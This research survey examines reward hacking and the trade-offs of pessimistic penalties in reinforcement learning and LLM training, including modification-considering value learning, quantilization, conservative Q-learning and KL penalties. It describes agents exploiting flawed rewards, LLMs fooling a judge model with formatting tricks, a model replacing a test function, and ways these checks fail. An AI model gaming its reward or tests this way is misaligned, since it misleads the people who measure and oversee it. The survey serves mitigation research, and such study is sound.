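Human judgments take time and money to collect, and an agent may have millions of experiences. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) has the agent do the checking instead. Before the agent learns from a surprising experience, it predicts how its behavior would change and evaluates that change by its current standards.

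The agent starts with a set of records that contain no hacks. From these it learns a reward model and a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. Then it handles each new experience as follows:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent keeps the experience and learns from it.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
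3. It simulates both copies from the same starting states and scores them with its current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent keeps the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the task.

In a task called Box Moving, the agent is supposed to move a box upward. In one version, a cell at the bottom gives a mistaken bonus of 5, and the most rewarding strategy is to keep pushing the box down. The current reward model doesn't yet include the bonus, so a copy of the agent that pursues the bonus scores worse, and the agent discards the experience. In another version, where the same bonus is at the top and doesn't interfere with the task, the agent keeps every experience and learns the best policy.

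The bonus is equally large and surprising in both versions, so a rule based only on how far the reward differs from expectations would treat them alike, as it would B and C. The agent can tell the two versions apart because it examines what each bonus would lead it to do.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each.

| Task | What the agent should do | Exploit |
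|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | Push it down to collect a bonus |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | Step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Move diamonds to a goal area | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay more |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm over a hidden button |
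| Ant | Run forward on four legs | Hit the ground hard enough to upset a sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward on two legs | Lower the front of the body to upset a sensor |

Ordinary agents learned the exploits. The new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, although it never observed that reward. Training on the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

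A simpler rule, which discarded every experience with a surprising reward, never reached the best performance in Box Moving because it also threw away useful information. This is direct evidence for the verification view, since the same surprises triggered both rules and only the one that checked them led to the task being fully learned.

Other comparisons make the check look less essential. An agent that froze its reward model after the initial training, and then kept every experience, matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In those five, the agent had already learned nearly everything it needed to know about the goal from the hack-free records. Without any initial training, the full method did no better than an ordinary agent. In Tomato Watering, the designers also had to give it a simulator that tracked which tomatoes were really wet, which was the information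 the exploit concealed.

Opryshko and colleagues also asked whether a penalty like the one Laidlaw and colleagues propose could have achieved the same result. Suppose a safe policy earns an observed return of 0, the best honest policy earns 50 and a hack earns 200. The honest policy is at distance 2 from the safe one, and the hack is at distance 3. The penalty must exceed 150 per unit of distance to rank the honest policy above the hack, but it must be less than 25 to rank the honest policy above the safe one, so no penalty strength does both. In Rocks and Diamonds, they found this problem in all ten runs with each of two distance measures. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed in 40 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the distance measure and on how they constructed the policies. These tests only rank three given policies, so a penalty might still lead to a useful compromise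 between them.

The method comes with a guarantee. If the agent's score for each copy is within ε of the copy's true value, the agent never rejects an experience that would improve its true performance by more than 2ε, and never accepts one that would reduce it by more than 2ε. The error ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q,

where n is the number of simulated steps, γ is how much each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward, and ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. In the gridworlds, γ was 0.95 and n was typically 30. An error of 0.01 in the reward model can then add up to 0.16 to ε. The errors are relative to the true reward, so the guarantee is useful only if the agent already has a fairly accurate idea of what its designers want.

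### What a check can miss

Critics of the verification view can point out that checks fail when consequences are delayed, hidden or beyond the judge's understanding, and that optimization tends to find such cases. Stronger optimization is more likely to find them, as with any flawed score.

Modification-considering value learning has each of these weaknesses. With γ = 0.95, a loss of 100 that arrives after 200 steps lowers a policy's score by less than 0.004. In early trials with short simulations, Opryshko and colleagues found that a hacking policy could outscore an honest one because the honest agent first had to cross several low-reward states. Longer simulations fixed this, but the designers could tell they were needed only because they knew which policy should have won. They also acknowledge that the method might not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners. Once the reward model has learned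 that hitting targets earns points, a policy that circles the lagoon looks like an improvement.

Human judges can also reject novel behavior that is good. A panel of experts that had to approve each of AlphaGo's moves might have rejected move 37, whose value became clear only much later in the game. For many real decisions, judges can't wait that long to see the results, and some decisions can't be undone.

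Supporters of verification can reply that penalizing novelty doesn't supply the missing judgment either. If nobody can tell whether an unfamiliar action will do harm in ten years, counting how often people have taken it won't reveal the answer. Deferring to a mentor helps only if the mentor can foresee the bad consequences or happens to avoid them.

The reply is right about information, but a penalty can still be useful without it. An agent that can't check a novel action has to decide whether to take it anyway, and refusing is sensible if most such actions are harmful or if a few would be disastrous. A better check would make the agent less dependent on the proportion of novel actions that are good, but designers would still have to estimate that proportion for actions the check doesn't cover.

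## Whether unobserved effects are more often harmful or beneficial

When nobody can check a novel action with a high proxy reward, whether to take it depends on p, the share of such actions that are genuine improvements. In the three-action example, p must exceed 0.625 for a novel action to be better in expectation than the familiar action A.

That threshold comes from how much the improvement B gains over A (0.3) and how much the exploit C loses (0.5). If improvements gain g and exploits lose l, taking the novel action is worthwhile when

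p > l/(l + g).

Keeping B's gain at 0.3 and making C worse gives these thresholds:

| C's loss relative to A | Share of improvements needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 90.9% |
| 30 | 99.0% |
| 300 | 99.9% |

The threshold stays below 1, but anyone who thinks a few unfamiliar actions would be disastrous needs to be nearly certain before taking one. Large gains lower the threshold. If C loses 0.5 and B gains 50, a p of 1 percent is enough. Two people who agree about all the recorded evidence can therefore still disagree about pessimism, because they make different assumptions about unobserved effects.

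### Can the data alone justify pessimism?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study this in a simple setting. There are K options, and option i has n_i noisy records of its true value, which lies between 0 and 1. A rule looks at the records and picks one option. Its regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the one it picks, averaged over the records it might have received. They compare rules that pick the option with the highest

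average of its records + α/√n_i.

When α is negative, the rule is pessimistic and ranks options by a lower confidence bound. The rule is neutral when α is zero and optimistic when α is positive.

In the worst case, all three do about equally well. No rule can guarantee a regret below some constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records for the least-recorded option. Every rule in the family matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, provided α isn't too large in either direction. The least-recorded option could be the best or the worst, so a pessimistic rule may wrongly avoid it and an optimistic rule may wrongly choose it, and these mistakes can lead to equal regret.

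The rules perform very differently on particular tasks. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has many records, while optimism does well if there is a good option and every worse option has many records. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when 30 percent of the records came from either the best or the tenth-best option, and optimism did best when the top options had hardly any records. If every well-observed option is bad, a pessimistic rule will pick a bad one however much data there is.

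Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best possible performance on every task. Their proof uses two mirror-image tasks, with option 1 better in the first and option 2 better in the second. A rule that favors option 1 does very well on the first task and badly on the second. The ratio of a rule's regret to the best achievable regret can become arbitrarily large as the amount of data grows.

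The theorem excludes a perfect rule, but both regrets may be tiny. With 100 records for each option, the construction gives one option a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, and the neutral rule then picks the wrong option less than one time in a trillion. In practice, the choice of rule matters mainly when some options have few records.

### Why pessimism wins on most tasks with many options

Xiao and colleagues do give a reason to favor pessimism. Suppose m of the K options, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one each. Their Proposition 1 shows that the pessimist has a lower regret bound than the optimist with probability at least

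1 − m!(K − m)!/K!.

The pessimist can find the best of the well-observed options. The optimist might pick any option with a single record, so its bound must allow for the worst of them. The pessimist's bound is therefore lower unless every well-observed option is worse than every other option. The fraction in the formula is the probability that this happens. With two options, one of them well observed, that probability is one half. With ten options, five of them well observed, it is 1 in 252, so pessimism has the better bound at least 99.6 percent of the time.

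A better bound doesn't always mean better results. Suppose 100 options have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each record has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If only one option is well observed, the proposition favors pessimism 99 percent of the time. But the pessimist nearly always picks that option, which is worth 0.5 on average, while the optimist picks the highest of 99 noisy records and gets about 0.7. If 50 options are well observed, the pessimist gets about 0.98 and the optimist still gets about 0.7. Pessimism does better when many options are well observed, and Xiao and colleagues' simulations confirm this for cases where a quarter or half of them are.

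The proposition also assumes that the well-observed options are a random draw, so that unfamiliar options are as good as familiar ones on average. Unfamiliar options may be worse than that if people mostly repeat what works, or better if a capable system has already discarded the bad candidates. The proposition counts the tasks on which pessimism is better without weighting them by how much is at stake.

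Xiao and colleagues also argue for pessimism by scoring rules differently. They divide a rule's regret on each task by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, which is roughly 1/√n when that option has n records. By this criterion, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly. For example, suppose the best option has a million records and another option, worse by 0.1, has one. The optimistic rule loses at least 0.05 on average, even though the best option's value is almost perfectly known.

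But the criterion gives less weight to the mistakes that pessimists make, because it divides each loss by the difficulty. If B is the best option and has one record, the difficulty is about 1, so missing B's gain of 0.3 counts as 0.3. If A is the best option and has 100 records, the difficulty is about 0.1, so choosing C and losing 0.5 counts as 5. A designer who averaged with these weights would need p to exceed 0.94 instead of 0.625. Xiao and colleagues present the result as showing that pessimism helps when the data contain enough information about the best option. Jin and colleagues' optimality result for pessimism likewise measures loss relative to the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path.

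### Starting from a prior, or trying the action once

Someone who has a view about p may do better without a penalty. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) assume that the designer starts with probabilities for how good each action might be and updates them on the data. They prove that penalizing uncertainty then increases regret even in some very simple problems, because an uncertain action may be much better than expected.

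Suppose A is worth exactly 0.6, and the true reward of a novel action is normally distributed with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A pessimist that subtracts one standard deviation values the novel action at 0.5, so it picks A. It then has a 10% chance of getting a reward more than 0.36 below that of the better action, while an agent that picks the novel action has the same chance of falling more than 0.16 below.

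This measure of regret counts a missed improvement the same as an equally large loss, which someone worried about disasters might reject. It also depends on the mean of 0.7. In the three-action example, choosing this mean amounts to assuming that p is 0.75, which the designer could not have learned from the data.

The threshold is much lower if an agent can try an action and go back. Suppose one try reveals the true reward, a bad try does no lasting damage, and the agent has 100 choices to make. C loses 0.5 once, while B gains 0.3 a hundred times, so trying the action is worthwhile if p exceeds 0.5/30.5, or about 1.6 percent.

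*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests this with two options. The first gives an average reward of 0.5, and the second never appears in the data. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always takes the first option. An agent without the penalty briefly tries the second, then commits to whichever is better. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if the second option is bad and much better if it is good.

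Whether pessimism or optimism works better therefore depends on how long the agent will keep acting. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) recommend pessimism for short deployments and a gradual move toward optimism in longer ones. Their algorithm does nearly as well as the better of the two strategies at any point. All of this requires feedback on the true reward, which the CoastRunners agent did not receive.

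### Limits on hidden harms and benefits

Carey asks how large unobserved effects can be, rather than how often they are harmful. The implicit reward, which is whatever the proxy leaves out, may be positive or negative, but it averages at least −k under the base distribution. This is because a teacher may leave something out of the score but must then demonstrate it properly. Carey looks for the strategy with the highest worst-case true reward, which depends on the limits on the implicit reward.

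| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizing the proxy or imitating, whichever guarantees more | max U − c or E_D[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating exactly | E_D[U] − k |

Here U is the proxy reward, E_Q is the average over the quantilizer's actions and E_D is the average over the base distribution. When c = 0, the first row is Taylor's guarantee for effects that can only be harmful.

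Possible hidden benefits make the quantilizer's guarantee worse. In the three-action example, k is 0.008 and a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees a true reward of 0.58 if hidden effects can only be harmful. If they can also be beneficial by up to 0.1, the guarantee drops to −0.32. In the base distribution's average, a hidden benefit of 0.1 from the common action A could offset large hidden harms from rare actions. But the quantilizer takes A less often than the base distribution does, and the harmful actions more often.

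A limit on hidden harms favors bolder behavior. If no action's true reward can be more than c below its score, maximizing the proxy guarantees 0.9 − c in the example, while imitation guarantees about 0.6. Maximizing therefore has the better guarantee if c is below about 0.3, even when it chooses an action that nobody has ever taken. Carey's theorem for this case states that both limits apply to every strategy, but the proof shows only that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating.

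If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large, every strategy except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly. Any other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The overused action might have a huge hidden harm that is canceled out, under the base distribution, by a huge hidden benefit from the underused one. This applies even to an agent that always chooses A to be safe. People take B one time in 100, and B might have a very large hidden benefit that offsets a hidden harm from A. The theorem therefore supports copying people, including their occasional risks, rather than avoiding unfamiliar actions.

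### Which assumption fits which agent

Carey concludes that quantilizing has useful theoretical guarantees only when hidden benefits are limited, although it may help more widely in practice. Narrow tasks often meet this condition, as Carey's pinball task does. Filling in tax forms probably meets it too if the agent's score covers accuracy and speed, since the unscored effects are mostly harmful, such as leaking someone's data. The condition would fail if people doing the job sometimes produced large benefits that the score missed, which the agent might not produce.

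An autonomous agent that runs a company for years is closer to the unlimited case. Its decisions may have very good or very bad effects long after anyone stops scoring them, so neither limit seems realistic. If we accept the theorem as stated, such an agent should only imitate people. It might work faster than they do, but it wouldn't make better decisions.

There are two problems with taking the theorem at face value. First, a trained imitator never matches people exactly, so when possible harms are unlimited, no real agent has any guarantee, and designers can't use the theorem to choose among real agents. Second, designers can limit the possible harms. A coding agent that works in a sealed test environment, with a person reviewing its output, can do much less damage than one with access to a live system. If the environment really is sealed, the case with limited harms may apply, and trying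 the highest-scoring program could be reasonable.

It may also be wrong to consider the worst case. It assigns the hidden harms to whichever actions the agent takes more often, as if an opponent had arranged them. Philosophers discuss a related worry that people may never know which action is best, because most consequences of any action are unpredictable. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple from complex sources of this worry and argues that the simple ones are not a problem. In the simple cases, we have no more reason to expect an unforeseeable effect from one action than from another, so the possibilities cancel out in expectation. For example, driving to work at eight instead of nine might indirectly cause a disaster, but it is just as likely to prevent one.

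Indifference of this kind is a good answer to unlimited worst cases for effects unrelated to how the agent chose its action, but a poor one for exploits. Because of the optimizer's curse, an action the agent picks for its high score is more likely to have a negative implicit reward. How much more likely depends on the domain and on how the agent searches.

### Estimating p in a real domain

The direct way to estimate p is to pick high-scoring novel actions at random and have people investigate them thoroughly. If 70 of 100 turn out to be improvements, a 95 percent confidence interval for p is about 60 to 78 percent, which is too wide to show whether p exceeds 62.5 percent. If 280 of 400 are improvements, the interval is about 65 to 74 percent, which is entirely above 62.5 percent.

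Higher stakes require far more checks. If C's loss is 300, novel actions are worth taking only if fewer than about one in 1,000 is an exploit. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 checks that find no exploits. An audit can therefore justify taking novel actions when mistakes do little harm, but rarely when they could be catastrophic.

Famous cases can't tell us whether unobserved effects are more often harmful or beneficial, because they aren't a random sample. Maximizing the proxy failed in all three of Carey's tasks, but Carey built them to study that failure. People remember AlphaGo's move 37 because it worked.

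Experiments with and without pessimism give indirect evidence. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* compares its agent, which has no uncertainty penalty, with leading methods on 33 datasets from simulated robots.

| Data | Datasets | Agent without a penalty was among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
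| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

A heavy penalty made this agent much worse on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. But on one medium-quality dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8.

The threshold helps explain this pattern. When the recorded behavior is poor, a novel action doesn't have to be as good to improve on it. If A were worth only 0.3, novel actions would be the better choice whenever p exceeded 0.25. When the data are narrow, the agent's predictions about unfamiliar actions are less reliable, so a smaller share of the actions it rates highly will be good. These results are only a rough guide for a designer, because the experiments tuned two settings for each dataset using the agent's true performance, which an offline designer can't observe.

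Stronger search can lower p, so even a careful estimate may become too high. Suppose one candidate in 100 is an improvement with a proxy reward of 0.9, and one in 10,000 is an exploit with a proxy reward of 1. An agent that takes the highest-scoring candidate will choose an exploit whenever it finds one. The table shows how often the agent's novel choices are improvements.

| Candidates searched | Share that are improvements |
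|---|---|
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% |

The share falls below 62.5 percent at about 4,700 candidates, even though the individual actions haven't changed and improvements are still a hundred times as common as exploits. An audit at 100 candidates would have found almost nothing wrong.

Training can have the same effect, as it did when Wong and colleagues' model learned to replace the test function.

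Search doesn't always lower p. It mostly helped AlphaGo, which could observe the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues' results suggest that stronger selection can keep helping if large scoring errors are rare enough. The danger is greatest when honest work has a maximum score and exploits can exceed it. In such domains, an estimate of p applies only to the amount of search that produced the actions people checked, so designers would have to repeat the audit whenever they train the agent longer or let it consider more candidates.

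## How much capability pessimism costs

A pessimistic agent gives up some real improvements along with the exploits, but its score alone doesn't show how many. If the score is a proxy reward, it may be lower only because the agent avoids exploits, which is not a loss of capability. Even if the true reward is lower, the agent may only be learning more slowly and would catch up with more training.

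The formula for the best KL-penalized policy helps distinguish slow learning from a lower limit on performance. For a problem where the right answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the table shows how often the best policy is right, given β and how often the reference policy is right.

| β | Reference is right once in 1,000 tries | Reference is right once in 10 billion tries |
|---|---|---|
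| 1 | 0.3% | Almost never |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 0.0002% |
| 0.01 | Almost always | Almost always |

A strong penalty lowers the best performance the agent can reach, but a weak one hardly does unless the reference assigns the right answer zero probability. Even without a penalty, training can only reinforce answers that the agent produces. If the agent samples eight answers to each problem, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a less than 1 percent chance of appearing among them.

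In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, varying reward size and β so that the reward gap between right and wrong answers was 5,000, 2,000 or 200 times β. At smaller ratios, accuracy leveled off later and ended lower. But even at 200, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 10^87, so the best policy would solve almost anything the reference can. The lower accuracy probably reflects slow learning, though Jia and colleagues note that their runs don't show where training would eventually end.

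If the pessimistic agent has lost novelty, by contrast, it should lack solutions that the reference rarely or never produces, even after long training or many attempts.

### Offline agents that undervalue what they know

Conservative Q-learning deliberately underestimates the value of actions. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) studies what happens when an agent trained this way on fixed data starts to act and learn from the results. Suppose the agent has learned to choose an action worth 0.6 but values it at −1. It then tries a worse action, receives 0.2, and ranks the worse action higher. Its performance drops until new experience corrects its estimate of the better action. The paper calls this unlearning.

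The repair, a one-line code change, stops the method from lowering an estimate already below the average return of the policy that produced the data. If that policy averages 0.5, the good action keeps an estimate of about 0.5, and the worse action's estimate doesn't rise above it. The estimates are still cautious, but now on a realistic scale.

They compared the two methods on 11 simulated robot tasks. The table shows the average score and some of the individual scores, out of 100, before and after the agent learned from its own actions.

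| Task | Conservative Q-learning | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diverse data | 65, then 98 | 75, then 98 |
| Picking up a ball | 50, then 97 | 49, then 99 |
| Large maze, diverse data | 25, then 87 | 33, then 95 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 56, then 50 | 38, then 80 |
| Turning a pen in the hand | 55, then 13 | 79, then 99 |
| Average of all 11 | 42, then 71 | 44, then 90 |

On the first two tasks, both agents ended up almost perfect, so excessive pessimism did little more than delay learning. On the kitchen and pen tasks, the unrepaired agent finished worse than it started, though it might have recovered if the runs had been longer. Nakamoto and colleagues think that conservative methods can eventually do well but waste experience on correcting their estimates. Average regret over the whole learning period, on a scale where 1 is worst, was 0.41 without the repair and 0.22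 with it.

Removing the pessimism altogether was worse. Agents that trained conservatively and then dropped the conservative term when they began to act fell from 42 to 29 on average. Agents that learned without the recorded data reached only 4. The loss therefore came from estimates that were much too low, and a designer could avoid most of it while keeping some pessimism.

The repair mattered most when the data were narrow. In a maze with varied data, the agent did about equally well with or without it. With data from a single scripted route, the unrepaired agent got worse when it began to act and didn't recover during the experiment. This is a problem because pessimism is also most justified when data are narrow.

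Other researchers make the penalty milder, as in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Chen, 2025) adds an imitation term to the step that updates the agent's value estimates. Chen and Chen argue that too much conservatism can prevent improvement, and they report better results than strong existing methods on standard datasets.

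### When the data override the reward

Offline benchmarks may hide some of the capability lost to pessimism, because agents can do well on them without using the true reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Agents trained on a hopping robot's data with these wrong rewards often did much better than both the policy that had collected the data and an agent that imitated that policy. They sometimes even did better than agents trained on the true reward. The effect appeared with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

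Li and colleagues explain this with a gridworld where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop early if someone touches the lava, but someone who reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic agent gives a very low value to anything outside the data, so it looks for behavior that it can continue for a long time while staying within it. The best way to do that is to go to the key. Pessimistic value iteration found this route with all three kinds of wrong reward, while imitation failed.

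They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximizes the recorded reward among policies that stay within the data over the long run. If all of those policies are good, the reward hardly matters. So the agent can do well if either the reward is right or the data favor good behavior, and it is safe if the data contain only safe situations.

Pessimism is useful against an exploit like C because an agent that is pessimistic enough, with only A in its data, will choose A even when the proxy reward strongly favors C. But it will also choose A when an accurate reward favors B. Li and colleagues warn that data can be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward won't produce the right behavior. They also find that collecting data with broader coverage makes a better policy available but leaves the agent more sensitive to errors in the reward.

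A high benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that a pessimistic agent can pursue a new goal. Li and colleagues suggest also training the agent with wrong rewards to see how much of its performance comes from the data. If the score barely changes, the benchmark is a poor test of whether the agent can find improvements that it could only have learned about from the reward.

### What a KL penalty costs when the score is reliable

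How much capability a language model loses to a KL penalty depends heavily on whether it can exploit the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward: a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one, and a language model that judged the response. Although the judge also saw the correct answer, the models learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

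The table shows percent accuracy on new problems. The last column is for gradient regularization, which penalizes the policy when small changes to its weights would sharply change its reward. It doesn't penalize distance from a reference.

| Reward | Model parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
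| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by about 8 points and the larger one's by almost nothing. With the judge, it kept the larger model from failing almost completely. β wasn't tuned for these tests, so a milder penalty might have lowered performance less.

Gradient regularization did best in all four cases, so designers can get at least some of the protection of a KL penalty without keeping the policy close to a reference. Xu and colleagues' results with a pessimistic reward model suggest the same for summaries. Gradient regularization assumes that an exploit often depends on small details, such as the exact formatting, so its high score disappears when those details change. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favor an exploit whose score is stable,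 although they didn't observe this. The circling boat in CoastRunners might be such a case if it could still hit the targets after small changes in its steering.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured the effect of different penalty strengths. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without a KL penalty until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, peaked. They then continued training from this best version, using it as the reference policy.

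| β | Accuracy during further training |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Fell after a delay |
| 1.0 | Stayed stable but didn't improve |

The model was learning habits that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. It wasn't exploiting a faulty score, because the reward checked whether answers were correct. Small penalties didn't prevent these habits because KL divergence, in the direction that training uses, rises little when a policy stops doing something the reference does. Suppose the reference uses two methods equally often and the new policy uses only one. The divergence is infinite in the opposite direction but only 0.69 nats in the direction used for training, even if the abandoned method is the one that works on new problems.

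At β = 1.0, the penalty prevented the decline but also suppressed useful changes. Huang and colleagues found better policies with another method. For each problem, they added one correct answer from the reference policy to the answers the model learned from. They also trained a mixture of the new policy and the reference policy instead of applying a KL penalty. The method raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 15.2 to 18.1 percent for one model and from 28.1 to 34.5 percent for another.

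These gains show that the stagnation at β = 1.0 meant missing real improvement, though not exactly how much. The sweep also tested no values between 0.1 and 1.0, and one of those might have allowed some improvement without a collapse.

### Dropping the reference or moving it

Some developers have removed the KL penalty from reasoning training. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and its academic partners, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. It also replaces the learned reward model with a check of the final answer, which removes much of the usual reason for a penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, also omits the penalty.

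*DAPO*, which trains without a KL penalty, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME to 50 points, compared with 30 for the team's first attempt using an existing algorithm. Training can therefore work well without the penalty, but this result doesn't show that removing it caused the gain. The team attributed the gain to five other changes, in a step-by-step comparison that didn't test the penalty separately.

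One of those changes relaxed a different restriction on rare behavior. The existing algorithm limits how much each update can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. If every update raised the rare token's probability by the full 20 percent, it would take 22 updates to reach 0.5. *DAPO* raises the limit to 28 percent, which reduces this to 16. The restriction delays rare behavior but doesn't rule it out, provided the agent keeps trying it.

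Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL divergence from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective. To address this, ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses such resets when progress stops or training becomes unstable, for example after a sharp drop in a model's score on programming problems.

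In theory, resetting the reference is the same as weakening the penalty. In the first round, the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(R/β). This becomes the reference for the second round, which multiplies it by exp(R/β) again and gives π₀ exp(2R/β). After k rounds, the best policy is proportional to

π₀ exp(kR/β),

which is also the result of a single round with β/k. In the three-action example, five rounds at β = 0.5 give the same probabilities as one round at β = 0.1.

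Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction by training models to summarize posts and scoring the summaries with a gold reward model. Resets with β = 0.3 and a fixed reference with β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards after the predicted number of rounds, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. The table shows how often the gold model scored each policy's summary above a reference summary, with the fixed penalty tuned for each model.

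| Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also kept the original reference and reduced β in each round so that the theoretical optimum matched that of resets at every stage. This helped, but less than resets did. They think long training between resets moves the policy into regions where its reward is less sensitive to small changes and where the reward model is more accurate. Their measurements fit this explanation, but their proof assumes continuous actions, while language models choose discrete tokens. On a set of general instructions, resets beat a fixed reference for only one of three model sizes.

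A poor score with a fixed reference may therefore overstate how much true reward is lost to caution, since another way of reaching the same theoretical policy can earn more. But resets also weaken the original safety argument, because β/k approaches zero as the rounds increase, and the penalty eventually stops keeping the agent near the policy its designers trusted.

### Does early caution make later hacking worse?

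In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative training can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on recorded preferences with three penalty strengths, then trained each version further against a group of learned reward models. They measured cumulative damage by adding up how far the proxy reward exceeded accuracy on GSM8K, after rescaling both. The total was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

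This is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six by chance, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeat runs. The second-stage penalty also grew with the first-stage penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early caution.

Their explanation is that a strong penalty reduces the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, and leaves it with fewer honest ways to improve. This experiment hardly supports that mechanism. Entropy was about 0.81 to 0.82 in all three versions, and the proof in their appendix implies that it should rise with a stronger penalty. Excessive caution might still cause trouble later, as it did for Nakamoto and colleagues' robots.

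### Can training go beyond the base model?

The most direct way to test for lost novelty is to give a model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 128 attempts about 72 percent of the time.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 10 percent of the time. After training, it always solves five of them and never solves the others. Its pass@1 rises from 10 percent to 50 percent, but its pass@128 falls from almost 100 percent to 50 percent.

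Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily.

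The base models seem to succeed through valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes existing solutions more likely without creating new ones. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

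Pessimism can't be the main cause of this narrowing, because it also happened in the controlled experiments, which had no KL penalty. Training itself had concentrated the model on fewer solutions. Making the trained model's output more random, until its entropy matched the base model's, recovered only part of the loss.

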